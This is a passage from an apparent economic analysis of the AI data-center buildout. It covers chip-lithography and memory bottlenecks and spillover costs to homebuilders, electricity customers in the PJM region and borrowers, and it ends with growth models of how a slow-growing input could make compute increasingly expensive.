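Doubt about demand probably held back ASML's expansion. Zeiss was slow to accept that it would need to supply 100 machines a year. Chipmakers were also cautious, and became noticeably more confident that AI demand would last only around the end of 2025, according to ASML. In April, ASML expected sales of €36–40 billion for 2026, Heise's *Lithography systems* reported, and by October it expected €44–45 billion. In September it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If ASML had already been expanding as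 fast as it physically could, it would have had much less room to raise its forecasts.

Dylan Patel also argued that nobody will pay to expand the whole chain. He agreed that giving Zeiss $10 billion would change things, but said that every other supplier would need money too and that the world is short of capital. The claim about capital isn't very convincing, since $10 billion is half a percent of the $2 trillion he expects the industry to invest in 2027. ASML spent about €1.1 billion buying its own shares in the second quarter.

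Coordination is the harder problem. The EUV supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, and extra mirrors are useless without extra lasers, moving stages and clean rooms. A lab that paid for mirrors would also have no claim on the chips, because ASML would sell the machines to a chipmaker such as TSMC, which might make processors for a rival. Labs could in principle solve this with contracts covering production from the mirror to the finished chip, but they would have to negotiate with several companies that already have more orders than they can fill.

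Some companies fund their suppliers. At the end of 2025, ASML had lent Zeiss's semiconductor business €1.91 billion and prepaid it €1.19 billion for optics, Tom's Hardware reports. The total is more than half of that business's annual revenue. Elon Musk wants to go further and build his own chip factory, Terafab, because he thinks existing chipmakers are expanding too slowly. Intel has joined the project, but Terafab could move the bottleneck to ASML, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*.

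### Ways to need fewer machines

Dwarkesh Patel suggested in March that builders could go back to older 7-nanometer chips, which factories can make without EUV. He compared Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer chip from 2020, with a chip two generations newer. Using the same number format, the newer chip does only about three times as many calculations per second, and much of that gain comes from better design. He thought old factories might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts if they could make modern designs.

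Dylan Patel replied that the gap is much wider, because large models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. In one test with Chinese models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were about 20 times as fast as the previous generation. Both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process, so this example shows how much design matters, which is partly Dwarkesh Patel's point. Dylan Patel thinks some of the improvements would work on a 7-nanometer chip and others wouldn't. He didn't rule out a return to older chips if compute became valuable enough. Older chips would need more electricity for the same work, so using them would ease the shortage of lithography but create a shortage of power.

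AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM and get three to four times as many bits from each wafer, but the processors would spend much of their time waiting for data. Labs could already offer much cheaper, slower service on existing hardware, and Dylan Patel says they don't because hardly anyone wants it. He estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its best model at the time by a factor of four or five if customers accepted half the speed. A longer-term fix is 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically and gets far more bits out of each EUV exposure. Manufacturers plan to introduce it around the end of the decade and will have to refit their factories to make it.

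Better chips and models already let builders get more AI out of each gigawatt. Dylan Patel estimates that hardware installed in 2026 does three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was also better and cheaper to run than GPT-4. These gains haven't reduced the demand for chips. An H100 that cost about $1.40 an hour to provide over a five-year life was renting for as much as $2.40 two or three years later, because newer models can do more valuable work on it.

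High rents also give owners a reason to keep old chips running, but doing so would add little capacity. If chips lasted exactly five years, the roughly 30 gigawatts installed before 2026 would all be retired by the end of 2030. On Dylan Patel's forecasts, builders would install roughly 340 gigawatts from 2026 through 2030, if installations in 2030 match those in 2029. Keeping all the old chips would add less than a tenth to that. They would also do much less work per watt and take up power and space that new chips could use.

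## What homebuilders, households and borrowers give up

Besides phone makers, AI companies compete with homebuilders for electricians, with households for electricity, and with homebuyers and governments for loans. When AI companies outbid these buyers, some of what the buyers give up is money that goes to suppliers, some is output that nobody produces, and some pays for new supply that other buyers can use later.

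### A transfer, a loss or an investment

In the earlier transformer example, AI builders' demand raised the price of a transformer from $1 million to $1.5 million. Utilities and manufacturers still bought 70 transformers, but paid an extra $35 million for them. That $35 million is a transfer from the buyers to the owners of the transformer factories, and the 70 transformers do the same work as before.

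The utilities and manufacturers also gave up 10 transformers. Each was worth at least $1 million to them, because they used to pay that much, but less than $1.5 million, because they refused to pay that. If the average was $1.25 million, the 10 transformers were worth $2.5 million more to them than they would have cost at the old price, so the transfer is 14 times as large as the loss. But this measures value by what people will pay, and a family that gives up on buying a house may need it more than the buyer who can still afford one.

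The factories also made 10 extra transformers, which add to the total supply, and the factories will still exist after the boom. Similarly, telephone companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and internet companies later used it cheaply.

In economic data, a transfer shows up as higher prices and supplier profits, while other buyers get about as much as before. Lost output shows up as fewer houses or phones, and new supply as rising total production and, once AI demand slows, lower prices. A fall in other buyers' purchases doesn't by itself show that AI caused it, since they may have wanted less anyway. This is the main difficulty with the evidence on housing.

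### Homebuilders

Homebuilders are having more trouble finding workers, even though residential contractors cut 27,800 jobs over the past year. In September, an average of 47% of homebuilders reported shortages across nine trades, up from 42% in April 2025, according to a National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) survey that Osmonbekov cites. That is more than at any time in the 2004–2006 housing boom, although builders started about a quarter fewer homes last year than in a typical year of that boom. A lack of buyers alone should have made workers easier to find.

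*Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce* (Once, 2026) reports an Oxford Economics comparison of the ten states that spend the most on data centers with the rest of the country. In the typical heavy-spending state, nonresidential construction employment has outgrown residential by 13.2% since late 2021, compared with 3.5% elsewhere. For electricians, plumbers and cooling contractors, the gap is 17.7%, compared with 4.6% elsewhere. If the ten states had followed the others, up to 45,000 more people would be building homes there. About 3.3 million Americans work in residential construction. If the ten states employ about 30% of them, in line with their share of the population, the missing workers equal up to 4.5% of those states' homebuilding workforce.

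Data centers probably account for only part of that gap. The comparison starts a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in the following years companies also built chip and battery factories in Arizona, Ohio, Georgia and Texas. Oxford Economics calls its findings "early signs of crowding out" and says the evidence on wages is suggestive but not conclusive.

Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, doubts that data centers alone explain the slump in homebuilding. He mostly blames mortgage rates and house prices that are high relative to incomes. Homebuilders' survey answers support him. In NAHB's *Builders’ Top Challenges for 2026* (2026), 84% named high interest rates as a serious problem in 2025, and 81% said buyers were waiting for prices or rates to fall. Only 61% named the cost or availability of labor, and slightly more named the cost or availability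 of land.

Construction spending also suggests that data centers are too small to be the main cause. KPMG's *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026) reports that data center construction rose 57% in a year, to an annual rate of $75.2 billion in July. That is an increase of about $27 billion. Total construction spending fell by 3.8%, or about $85 billion, so spending on everything else fell by about $112 billion. Even if every extra dollar spent on data centers had displaced a dollar of other construction, that would explain only about a quarter of the $112 billion fall.

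Spending on factory construction fell by 22%, or about $48 billion, over the same year, which is more than data center spending rose. Some of the electricians on data center sites presumably came from chip and battery plants that were finishing anyway. But these figures are in dollars, and a dollar of data center construction may need more electricians than a dollar of housing.

Some homebuilding workers may have left because there was too little work. Ed Brady, who runs NAHB's training institute, told The Center Square that many people who worked in housing are going to data centers because the housing market "is not as strong". If a homebuilder had already let an electrician go, hiring her at a data center did not reduce the number of houses built. An economist at Oxford Economics similarly says the buildout is cushioning the effects of a weak housing market.

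A study could distinguish between the two explanations by following counties before and after a large data center breaks ground and comparing them with similar counties where construction started later or never. Mortgage rates affect both groups, so if weak demand explains the slump, subcontractors should become cheaper and easier to book in both. If data centers are taking workers, homes should take longer to build and subcontractors' bids should rise in the counties that have data centers. Bids should rise most for electricians and plumbers and only a little for roofers. Payroll records that follow individual workers could also show whether electricians left homebuilders who still had work for them.

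Developers don't choose counties at random, so the counties that attract data centers may already have been growing faster, which would bias the comparison. One solution is to predict data center locations from transmission lines and gas pipelines that existed before the AI boom, and use only the part of the buildout that this older infrastructure explains.

The closest evidence comes from immigration enforcement. Osmonbekov reports a KPMG analysis of 2008 to 2013, when enforcement shrank the construction workforce. Affected counties built fewer homes, and the quality-adjusted price of new homes rose by 12–17% within three years. The dates match those of Secure Communities, a federal program that reached counties at different times, so researchers can compare counties that had it with counties that didn't yet.

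This shows that losing construction workers can reduce homebuilding and raise prices even in a weak market. It is weaker evidence of how much data centers affect either one, because enforcement mostly removed immigrant laborers, not licensed electricians, and removed them from the area altogether. Data centers also bring in workers from other states and may train new ones. Construction wages didn't rise in the affected counties, whereas pay for the trades that data centers need has been rising faster than average.

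The harm to housing may come later. When mortgage rates fall and buyers return, homebuilders will want their electricians back, but Oxford Economics expects fewer workers to be available. It estimates that the country is short about 3 million homes. It also warns that homebuilding would recover slowly even if the data center boom collapsed, because apprentices who would have trained on houses will have trained elsewhere or not at all.

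Projects other than homes are being canceled too. In the Associated General Contractors of America survey, 55% of firms had seen a project other than a data center canceled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months. Rising costs were the most common reason, given by 34% of firms, and 27% blamed financing. Data centers may have contributed to both, but so did tariffs and diesel, which cost 44% more in July than a year earlier. KPMG found that construction inputs other than labor cost 7.2% more.

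### Electricity bills in the PJM region

The effect on electricity customers is easier to see because PJM, the grid operator, publishes the price it pays power plants in its capacity auctions. Plants receive this money on top of what they earn from selling electricity. For each auction, PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve. Plant owners then submit offers, and PJM accepts the cheapest first until it has enough capacity. It pays every plant it selects the same price, set by the most expensive offer it needs or by a cap.

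That single price makes a small increase in demand very expensive for existing customers. Suppose they need 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-day, and data centers add another 5 megawatts. There are few spare plants, so the price rises to $300. Existing customers' daily bill rises from $3,000 to $30,000, while the data centers pay $1,500 a day, about 5% of the total increase they caused.

PJM's capacity price rose elevenfold, from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $325 for the year beginning in June 2028. Most of the rise came in a single step, to $269.92 for the year beginning in June 2025. The $325 price, set in July 2026, was the maximum allowed, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The total cost of the capacity PJM buys rose from $2.2 billion a year to $16.4 billion.

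Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and include the cost in their rates. A household that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would cost its supplier about $32 a year at the old price and about $356 at $325 per megawatt-day. Customers of utilities that own power plants are partly protected, because those plants earn the higher price too. New Jersey customers have no such protection. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the state's utility regulator, describes them as "directly and fully exposed" and puts the increase in the average bill at 17–20% in 2025.

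PJM's independent market monitor estimates how much of this is due to data centers by working out what the auctions would have cost without them. Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that the monitor attributes to data centers $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the cost of the latest auction and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four. The estimate includes data centers that PJM expects but that don't exist yet.

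Data centers pay some of that themselves. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that they accounted for 9% of the region's wholesale power costs in the first part of 2026. If they pay a similar share of the capacity charges, other customers pay about $27 billion over the four years. That is about $100 per year for each of the region's 67 million people, including what businesses pay.

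PJM's wholesale costs rose by about $23.5 billion in 2025 (Utility Dive, 2026). Capacity accounted for about a third of the increase, and most of the rest came from the price of the electricity itself, which depends heavily on fuel and weather as well as on demand.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis argue in *Full of Cold Air* that bills rose by around 20% mainly because of how PJM, the grid operator, designs its auction and models supply and demand. They estimate that errors in PJM's model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model to the industry, but PJM's records give their argument some support. In the auction where the price rose ninefold, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, and it bought 8% less capacity than the year before, although the auction covered a larger area.

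Both explanations can be right. When almost every plant is already needed, a few gigawatts more supply or less demand changes the price sharply. Removing the data centers would have prevented much of the increase, and a better model might have too. The $29.4 billion and $12 billion estimates therefore overlap and shouldn't be added together.

The price cap began as an agreement with the governor of Pennsylvania, and PJM has since extended it to four auctions. The market monitor estimates that it saved customers $13.1 billion in the first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. The cap reduces what customers pay power plant owners but doesn't end the shortage. In July PJM bought 6.8 gigawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard. Data centers also benefit from the cap, and everyone in the region shares the higher risk of blackouts, so households give up some reliability.

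Despite these prices, new plants and upgrades provided only 525 megawatts in the July auction, which was 0.4% of what PJM bought and less than in the previous auction. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment and the auction itself. It guarantees a price for one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay for itself, and developers don't know how many data centers will arrive or how the rules will change in that time. So far, nearly all the extra money has gone to the owners of existing plants.

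Google, Meta and Microsoft promised at the White House in March to protect other customers from the costs of data centers. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, says PJM's current rules make that impossible. He wants data centers to either contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, with 15-year contracts that would give developers a reason to build. In November the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

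### When a large customer lowers bills

A data center can also make electricity cheaper for its neighbors. Most of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a utility that sells more electricity can charge less for each unit. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines and power plants and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, or $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2.5 million. If the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to $80 per megawatt-hour for everyone. If it must spend another $250 million a year to serve the data center, the cost stays at $100. If it must spend more than that, existing customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

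In recent years, growth in electricity use has usually helped keep prices down. *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares prices across states. Between 2019 and 2024, prices generally fell after inflation in the states where electricity use grew fastest, and tended to rise where use shrank.

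But those years ended before PJM's new capacity prices reached bills, and many grids still had room for more customers. In much of the PJM region, those prices are now on bills and the grid no longer has that room. A household there may save by sharing the cost of its local lines with a data center but lose more through the capacity price. In July that price was the same throughout the region, so households in towns without a data center pay for demand in Northern Virginia without that saving.

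Costs are also shared only if the data center arrives and stays. If a utility builds a substation for a customer who never arrives, it has to recover the money from its other customers. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that utilities are therefore asking developers for more money in advance. In the same article, Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies attributes only about half of the growth in US electricity demand to data centers. The rest comes from electric vehicles, heating and new factories.

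### Borrowers

SemiAnalysis expects the AI buildout to borrow roughly $5 trillion, and lenders have a limited amount of money at any one time. A pension fund that buys Meta's bonds has to hold less of something else. If it sells government bonds, their price falls and their interest rate rises. Mortgage rates tend to rise too, because the same investors buy mortgages and compare the returns.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel suggested that the big technology companies might borrow at 8%, instead of the 5–6% that Meta has recently paid. He thought this would raise everyone else's rates by about 2.5 percentage points too. He acknowledged that both figures are guesses, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Investors who already own a lot of AI debt may demand a higher rate to take on more of the same risk, but that doesn't make a loan to a supermarket riskier.

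Estimates for government borrowing suggest a smaller effect on interest rates. In *New Evidence on the Interest Rate Effects of Budget Deficits and Debt* (2009), Thomas Laubach found that long-term rates rise by 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points when expected federal debt rises by 1% of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office uses about 0.02. The $5 trillion is about 16% of US GDP, so if AI debt had the same effect as federal debt, interest rates would rise by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

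That is probably a better starting point than 2.5 points, but it could be too high or too low. Lenders around the world will buy AI debt, which spreads the effect. Chipmakers are also earning large profits from the boom, and Patel expects them to finance some of the construction, so some of the money paid to them can return as loans. On the other hand, the federal government is also borrowing about $2 trillion a year, and lenders may become less willing as the total grows.

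Homebuyers would notice a half-point increase, which raises the monthly payment on a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage from about $2,530 at 6.5% to about $2,660 at 7%. An increase of 2.5 points, to 9%, would raise the payment to about $3,220, and many buyers would drop out. So if AI borrowing raises mortgage rates, some of the slump that Simonson attributes to those rates is also an effect of the buildout. KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026) links the rise in long-term rates to growing public and private debt as well as inflation, but it doesn't separate AI debt from the rest.

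Companies with weaker credit are more exposed to higher borrowing costs. In early 2026 The Information reported an estimate of $300 billion in AI debt for the year and expected the higher cost to fall mainly on borrowers such as Oracle and the compute rental company CoreWeave. Both are AI builders, so the AI industry bears some of the higher cost itself. Patel also mentions telephone companies, food manufacturers and banks, which depend on debt and don't have AI revenue to pay for it.

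Higher rates would raise governments' interest costs gradually, as they replace old debt. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a one-point rise would increase the share of US tax revenue spent on interest from 20% to 25% over five years. A half-point rise would bring it to about 22.5%. He worries more about countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria, which have little tax revenue and a lot of debt that comes due soon. He recalled that around 40 countries defaulted in the 1980s after the US central bank raised interest rates. But rates rose by more than five points then, about ten times the increase that the economists' estimates imply for AI debt.

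### What happened in oil, coal and mining booms

Economists have studied this kind of outbidding for decades in places that discover oil or gas. The new industry raises wages, other employers can't match them, and exporting factories lose business. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble that natural gas exports caused for Dutch manufacturers.

In the United States, oil and gas booms did little harm to manufacturing as a whole. Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston, in *Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (2018), combined data on how much oil and gas lay under each county with census records on individual factories. Because geology determined where the oil and gas were, this approach avoids the problem of developers choosing places that were already growing. During booms, wages rose in the counties with more oil and gas, but manufacturing grew there too. Many local factories supplied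 the drillers or sold to nearby residents, who had more to spend. Factories that did neither and competed in distant markets tended to shrink.

The AI buildout has followed a similar pattern so far. Makers of turbines and transformers are expanding, while phone makers, who buy the same inputs but sell little to data centers, are shrinking. The comparison fits homebuilders less well. An oil boom brings people who stay and need houses, but a data center needs thousands of workers for a year or two and then relatively few. Local homebuilders therefore face competition for electricians without gaining as many new buyers.

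A bust can also hurt a local economy more than the boom helped it. Dan Black, Terra McKinnish and Seth Sanders studied Appalachian coal counties in *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (2005). For every 10 coal jobs added in the 1970s, the counties gained fewer than 2 jobs in local construction, shops and services, but for every 10 coal jobs lost in the 1980s, they lost about 3.5. If data centers follow the same pattern, towns that have lost their electricians to the boom are unlikely to recover quickly after it.

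A boom can make a country richer overall while hurting some of its industries. Peter Downes, Kevin Hanslow and Peter Tulip estimated for Australia's central bank in 2014 that the country's mining boom had raised household income per person by 13% by 2013 and left manufacturing output about 5% lower than it would have been. Much of the gain came from the high prices that foreigners paid for Australian ore. Americans pay many of the AI boom's higher prices themselves, so they can't assume they will gain as much.

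The American evidence also suggests that the buildout hurts particular buyers more than the whole economy. More than a third of construction firms cut their workforce over the past year. If AI builders were taking workers and materials from everyone, other contractors would be fully booked and turning work away. The $27 billion that data centers have added to other PJM customers' capacity costs comes to about $7 billion a year, or roughly 0.02% of US GDP, and most of it is a transfer. A half-point rise in interest rates would affect far more people, but it is the least certain of these effects.

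The averages don't show how much the effects overlap. Virginia, Ohio, Illinois and Indiana are on Oxford Economics' list of the ten most data-center-heavy states, and the PJM electricity grid covers all or part of each. A family that wants to buy a new house there may face a higher mortgage rate, a higher electricity bill and a builder who can't find an electrician, even if the local economy is growing.

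## Whether the premium stays affordable as the buildout grows

The AI buildout has matched or beaten several prominent forecasts from 2024 and 2025, though a gigawatt of capacity probably costs 20% to 50% more than it did when those forecasts were made. The companies at the frontier can afford that. But when one input grows much more slowly than the rest, its price can rise slowly for a year or two and then very fast, so the record up to 2026 is weak evidence about whether the premium will still be affordable in 2030.

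### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to draw about 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. The first forecast was almost exactly right, since the largest site had about 1,037 megawatts of hardware in November 2026. The second may be too high for a single site. The largest site's capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace it will be about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2028.

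Forecasts of AI capacity for the whole United States have risen. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the country had about 5 gigawatts of AI capacity and could have more than 50 by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. A year later, Ostrovsky estimated that capacity would reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continued.

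Part of that jump may come from counting differently. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's count for the full facilities was 30. If 50–70% of that was in the United States, the country had 5–7 gigawatts counting only chips, or 15–21 counting full facilities. SemiAnalysis expects American data centers to add 21 gigawatts in 2026, which would bring the full-facility count to 36–42. The country would then pass 50 gigawatts in 2027, three years early. If the 2025 forecast counted only chips, the buildout is still ahead of it, but by less.

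CSIS correctly said in 2025 that new large gas plants would come online too late to help, but builders found enough power without them to keep adding capacity.

The rise in the cost of a gigawatt is harder to measure because the published estimates cover different equipment. Epoch AI's account of the Abilene site gave $32 billion for a planned 1.2 gigawatts, or $32–37 billion per gigawatt of hardware after allowing for cooling and other overheads. Its later model of a one-gigawatt site comes to $44 billion, about 20–40% more. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the servers and networking alone cost $40–50 billion per gigawatt.

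Memory prices give a second estimate of the premium. TrendForce puts memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If those companies pay twice the old price for memory, their total capital spending is 31% higher than it would have been at the old price. If they pay four times the old price, it is 54% higher.

The newest chips also do more work per watt, three to five times as much by Patel's estimate. If that is right, each unit of computing costs 50–70% less even when a gigawatt costs 50% more.

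### Slower growth, larger additions

Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. The table adds these to two starting points, using 95 for 2029 and ignoring retired chips.

| End of year | Gigawatts added | Total, from 30 in 2025 | Growth | Total, from 50 in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 60 | 100% | 80 | 60% |
| 2027 | 50 | 110 | 83% | 130 | 63% |
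| 2028 | 70 | 180 | 64% | 200 | 54% |
| 2029 | 95 | 275 | 53% | 295 | 48% |

From Epoch AI's base of 30 gigawatts, the growth rate falls by almost half in three years, while the capacity added rises every year and more than triples. People who think scarce inputs cap the buildout can cite the falling growth rate, and those who think money solves the problem can cite the rising additions.

The slowdown also depends on the starting point. Patel said that the 2026 additions would not double the installed total, and agreed that the world would have over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028. The first statement implies a starting total above 30 gigawatts, and the second implies about 50 or more. With a starting total of 50 gigawatts, growth falls only from 60% to 48%.

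Rents are better evidence than either number. They should fall if growth slows because customers want less compute, and rise if it slows because inputs are scarce. Patel says they have started to rise. Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and, judging by deals already signed, will take 40–50% in 2027. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt-year, instead of $10–15 million, to get 70–80% in 2028, because almost anyone can make money on compute at the old price.

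### One slow input among fast ones

Suppose builders double most inputs every year, but one input, say grid power, grows by only 10% a year. Grid power starts at 10% of total cost, and the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else is 0.5. The production function used earlier for a fixed supply of grid power then gives these results, with every quantity shown as a multiple of its starting level.

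| Year | Everything else | Slow input | Compute | Growth in compute | Slow input's cost share | Cost per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.8 | 85% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.21 | 3.3 | 76% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.33 | 5.3 | 64% | 40% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.46 | 8.0 | 51% | 55% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 38% | 69% | 8.3 |

The last column assumes that all other prices stay the same. Growth in compute is roughly an average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of cost. At first the slow-growing input has a small weight, so it barely affects the average. As it becomes scarcer, its price rises, its weight grows, and it pulls the average down. By year ten compute would be growing 12% a year.

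Builders would stop doubling everything else long before that. Early in the third year, when growth is still above 60%, the increase in the cost of compute passes 72%, the most Anthropic could have absorbed in the third quarter of 2026.

Economists call a slower version of this process Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Performing a string quartet takes four players as long as it did in 1800, while factories have become far more productive. Factory wages rise with productivity, and orchestras must raise pay too or lose musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying nearly as many concerts, a growing share of spending goes to the part of the economy where productivity improves least. In the buildout, wiring substations could likewise become relatively expensive because its productivity improves slowly.

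Baumol's cost disease slows growth without stopping it, and the economy can usually adjust because workers can move into the occupations where productivity grows slowly. That adjustment doesn't work for planning permits, because workers can't substitute for them.

Some real inputs grow about as slowly as the one in the example. GE Vernova plans to increase its turbine output from 20 gigawatts a year to 30 by 2030, which is growth of 11% a year. Over the same period, the stock of EUV lithography machines should grow by about 22% a year, and the number of American electricians by less than 1%.

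The buildout has been able to grow faster than the supply of these inputs because AI builders can take a larger share of the total. If supply grows 10% a year and AI's purchases double each year, a sector that starts with 5% of the market can go on for five years before it needs all of it. Starting from 20%, it has less than three years, and from a third, less than two. Slow supply growth can therefore go unnoticed until AI is buying nearly all of an input. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the economic forecasters Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil in 2025, he put AI's share of TSMC's most advanced production at about 5%. The chips for the 2026 buildout need about a third of the world's EUV capacity. The two measures differ, but AI's share can't make many more jumps of that size.

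SemiAnalysis's spending forecast leaves little room for an input like the one in the table. It expects $11 trillion of spending between 2024 and 2029, with about $9.4 trillion of that from 2027 to 2029, when Patel expects 215 gigawatts of additions. That is about $44 billion per gigawatt, an affordable rise of a third from $33 billion in 2026, and some of the money will pay for buildings and power plants that open later. Anyone who relies on this forecast is therefore assuming that no important input stays slow to expand.

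### How growth models treat the slow input

Economists who model AI and growth usually study the whole economy. Their work is relevant to the buildout because it describes how fast a supply chain can expand and how much richer AI's customers might become.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) models production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. They call the scarcest tasks "weak links". In their model, if AI did all the tasks of today's software industry with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 2%, because software is about 2% of the economy and everything else would be unchanged. If AI did half of all work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 20%, though that work accounts for about a third of GDP.

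Their evidence for a low elasticity comes partly from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income paid to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The same effect that causes cost disease shrinks the share earned by the fastest-growing input.

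Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with two rates of machine improvement. If machines improve relative to people as they have across American business, by 3.6% a year, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5% a year, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060. But if people must always do some small share of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth accelerates only once machines do the vast majority of the weak links.

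The main objection is that automation may proceed much faster than it has in the past. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 for this reason. Jones and Tonetti's dates are also less well supported than their low elasticity. They extend a shaky historical record, having asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic".

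Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which a single planner decides how much to invest in compute. The tasks in it are complements too, but it treats supply chains differently. The cost of expanding depends on how fast compute grows relative to the existing stock. If a year's additions are a fraction g of the stock, each unit costs

[(1 + ag)^χ − 1] / (χag)

times what it would cost if the industry expanded very slowly. Here a sets how early the strain begins, and χ sets how steeply costs climb. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. With a at 1 and χ at 3, which are illustrative, adding 30 gigawatts to 30 costs 2.3 times the unhurried price. Adding 95 gigawatts to 180 costs only 1.6 times as much.

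On Patel's forecast, the premium shrinks between 2026 and 2029, whereas in the slow-input example it rises steeply. The difference comes from *GATE*'s assumption that a supply chain that has tripled in size can add three times as much capacity with no more strain. That is reasonable for server assembly and perhaps for transformers, but a county doesn't approve three times as many substations because the industry has tripled. *GATE* describes its adjustment costs as highly uncertain. It also notes that modeling a single planner leaves out market prices and competition between labs, so the model can't show one lab bidding up the price another pays for turbines.

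Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 about an "industrial explosion", in which AI first directs human workers and robots later replace them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving estimates how fast this could go, using official tables of what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He finds that the economy could double its stock of factories and machines in about a year if robots and AI did all the work and owners reinvested all the output. This is similar to other estimates that assume full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's. If people consumed part of the output, doubling would take closer to two years.

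Binder gets this result because he assumes full automation, which removes the one input that can't double every year, human labor. Steel, machinery and power plants are all made from each other, so each can grow as fast as the rest. He accepts that standard economic forecasts could still be right if full automation never happens. He also checks several physical limits and finds that poorer metal ores barely reduce the growth rate. Construction delays matter more, because at that speed the economy doubles more than once in the two years it can take to build a factory. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, energy is the industry that takes longest to reproduce itself.

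In the comments on Part 1, one reader raised the objection that matters most for the buildout, expecting advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times, but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader sector. The mirrors in EUV machines are a good candidate because they have only one supplier, and an industry-wide average would mostly hide a shortage there.

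Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that robot output has been doubling about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, though that is about 30 times current production. Binder's own *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* allows several years for the economy to shift from consumer goods to machinery. Even if Binder is right about the long run, robots are unlikely to relieve a shortage of electricians in 2028.

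### What would keep the premium affordable

In the example with one slow input, suppose new factories open after year three and that input's supply then grows by 50% a year instead of 10%. By year five, compute has grown 16-fold instead of 11-fold and is still growing 73% a year. A unit of compute costs 3.9 times its original price instead of 8.3 times. That is still too much for Anthropic at its 2026 margins, so the timing of new supply matters as much as its size. Memory is the input most likely to follow this path, since all three large makers are opening new factories now.

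Easier substitution helps more. If the elasticity is 0.8 instead of 0.5 from the start, and the slow input grows at the same rate as before, compute grows 21-fold in five years and its cost rises by 69%, just within Anthropic's 72%. Elasticities tend to rise as people adapt. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder argues that today's production methods suit today's prices, and that firms would choose different methods if prices changed, much as data center developers turned to on-site gas when waits for grid connections grew longer.

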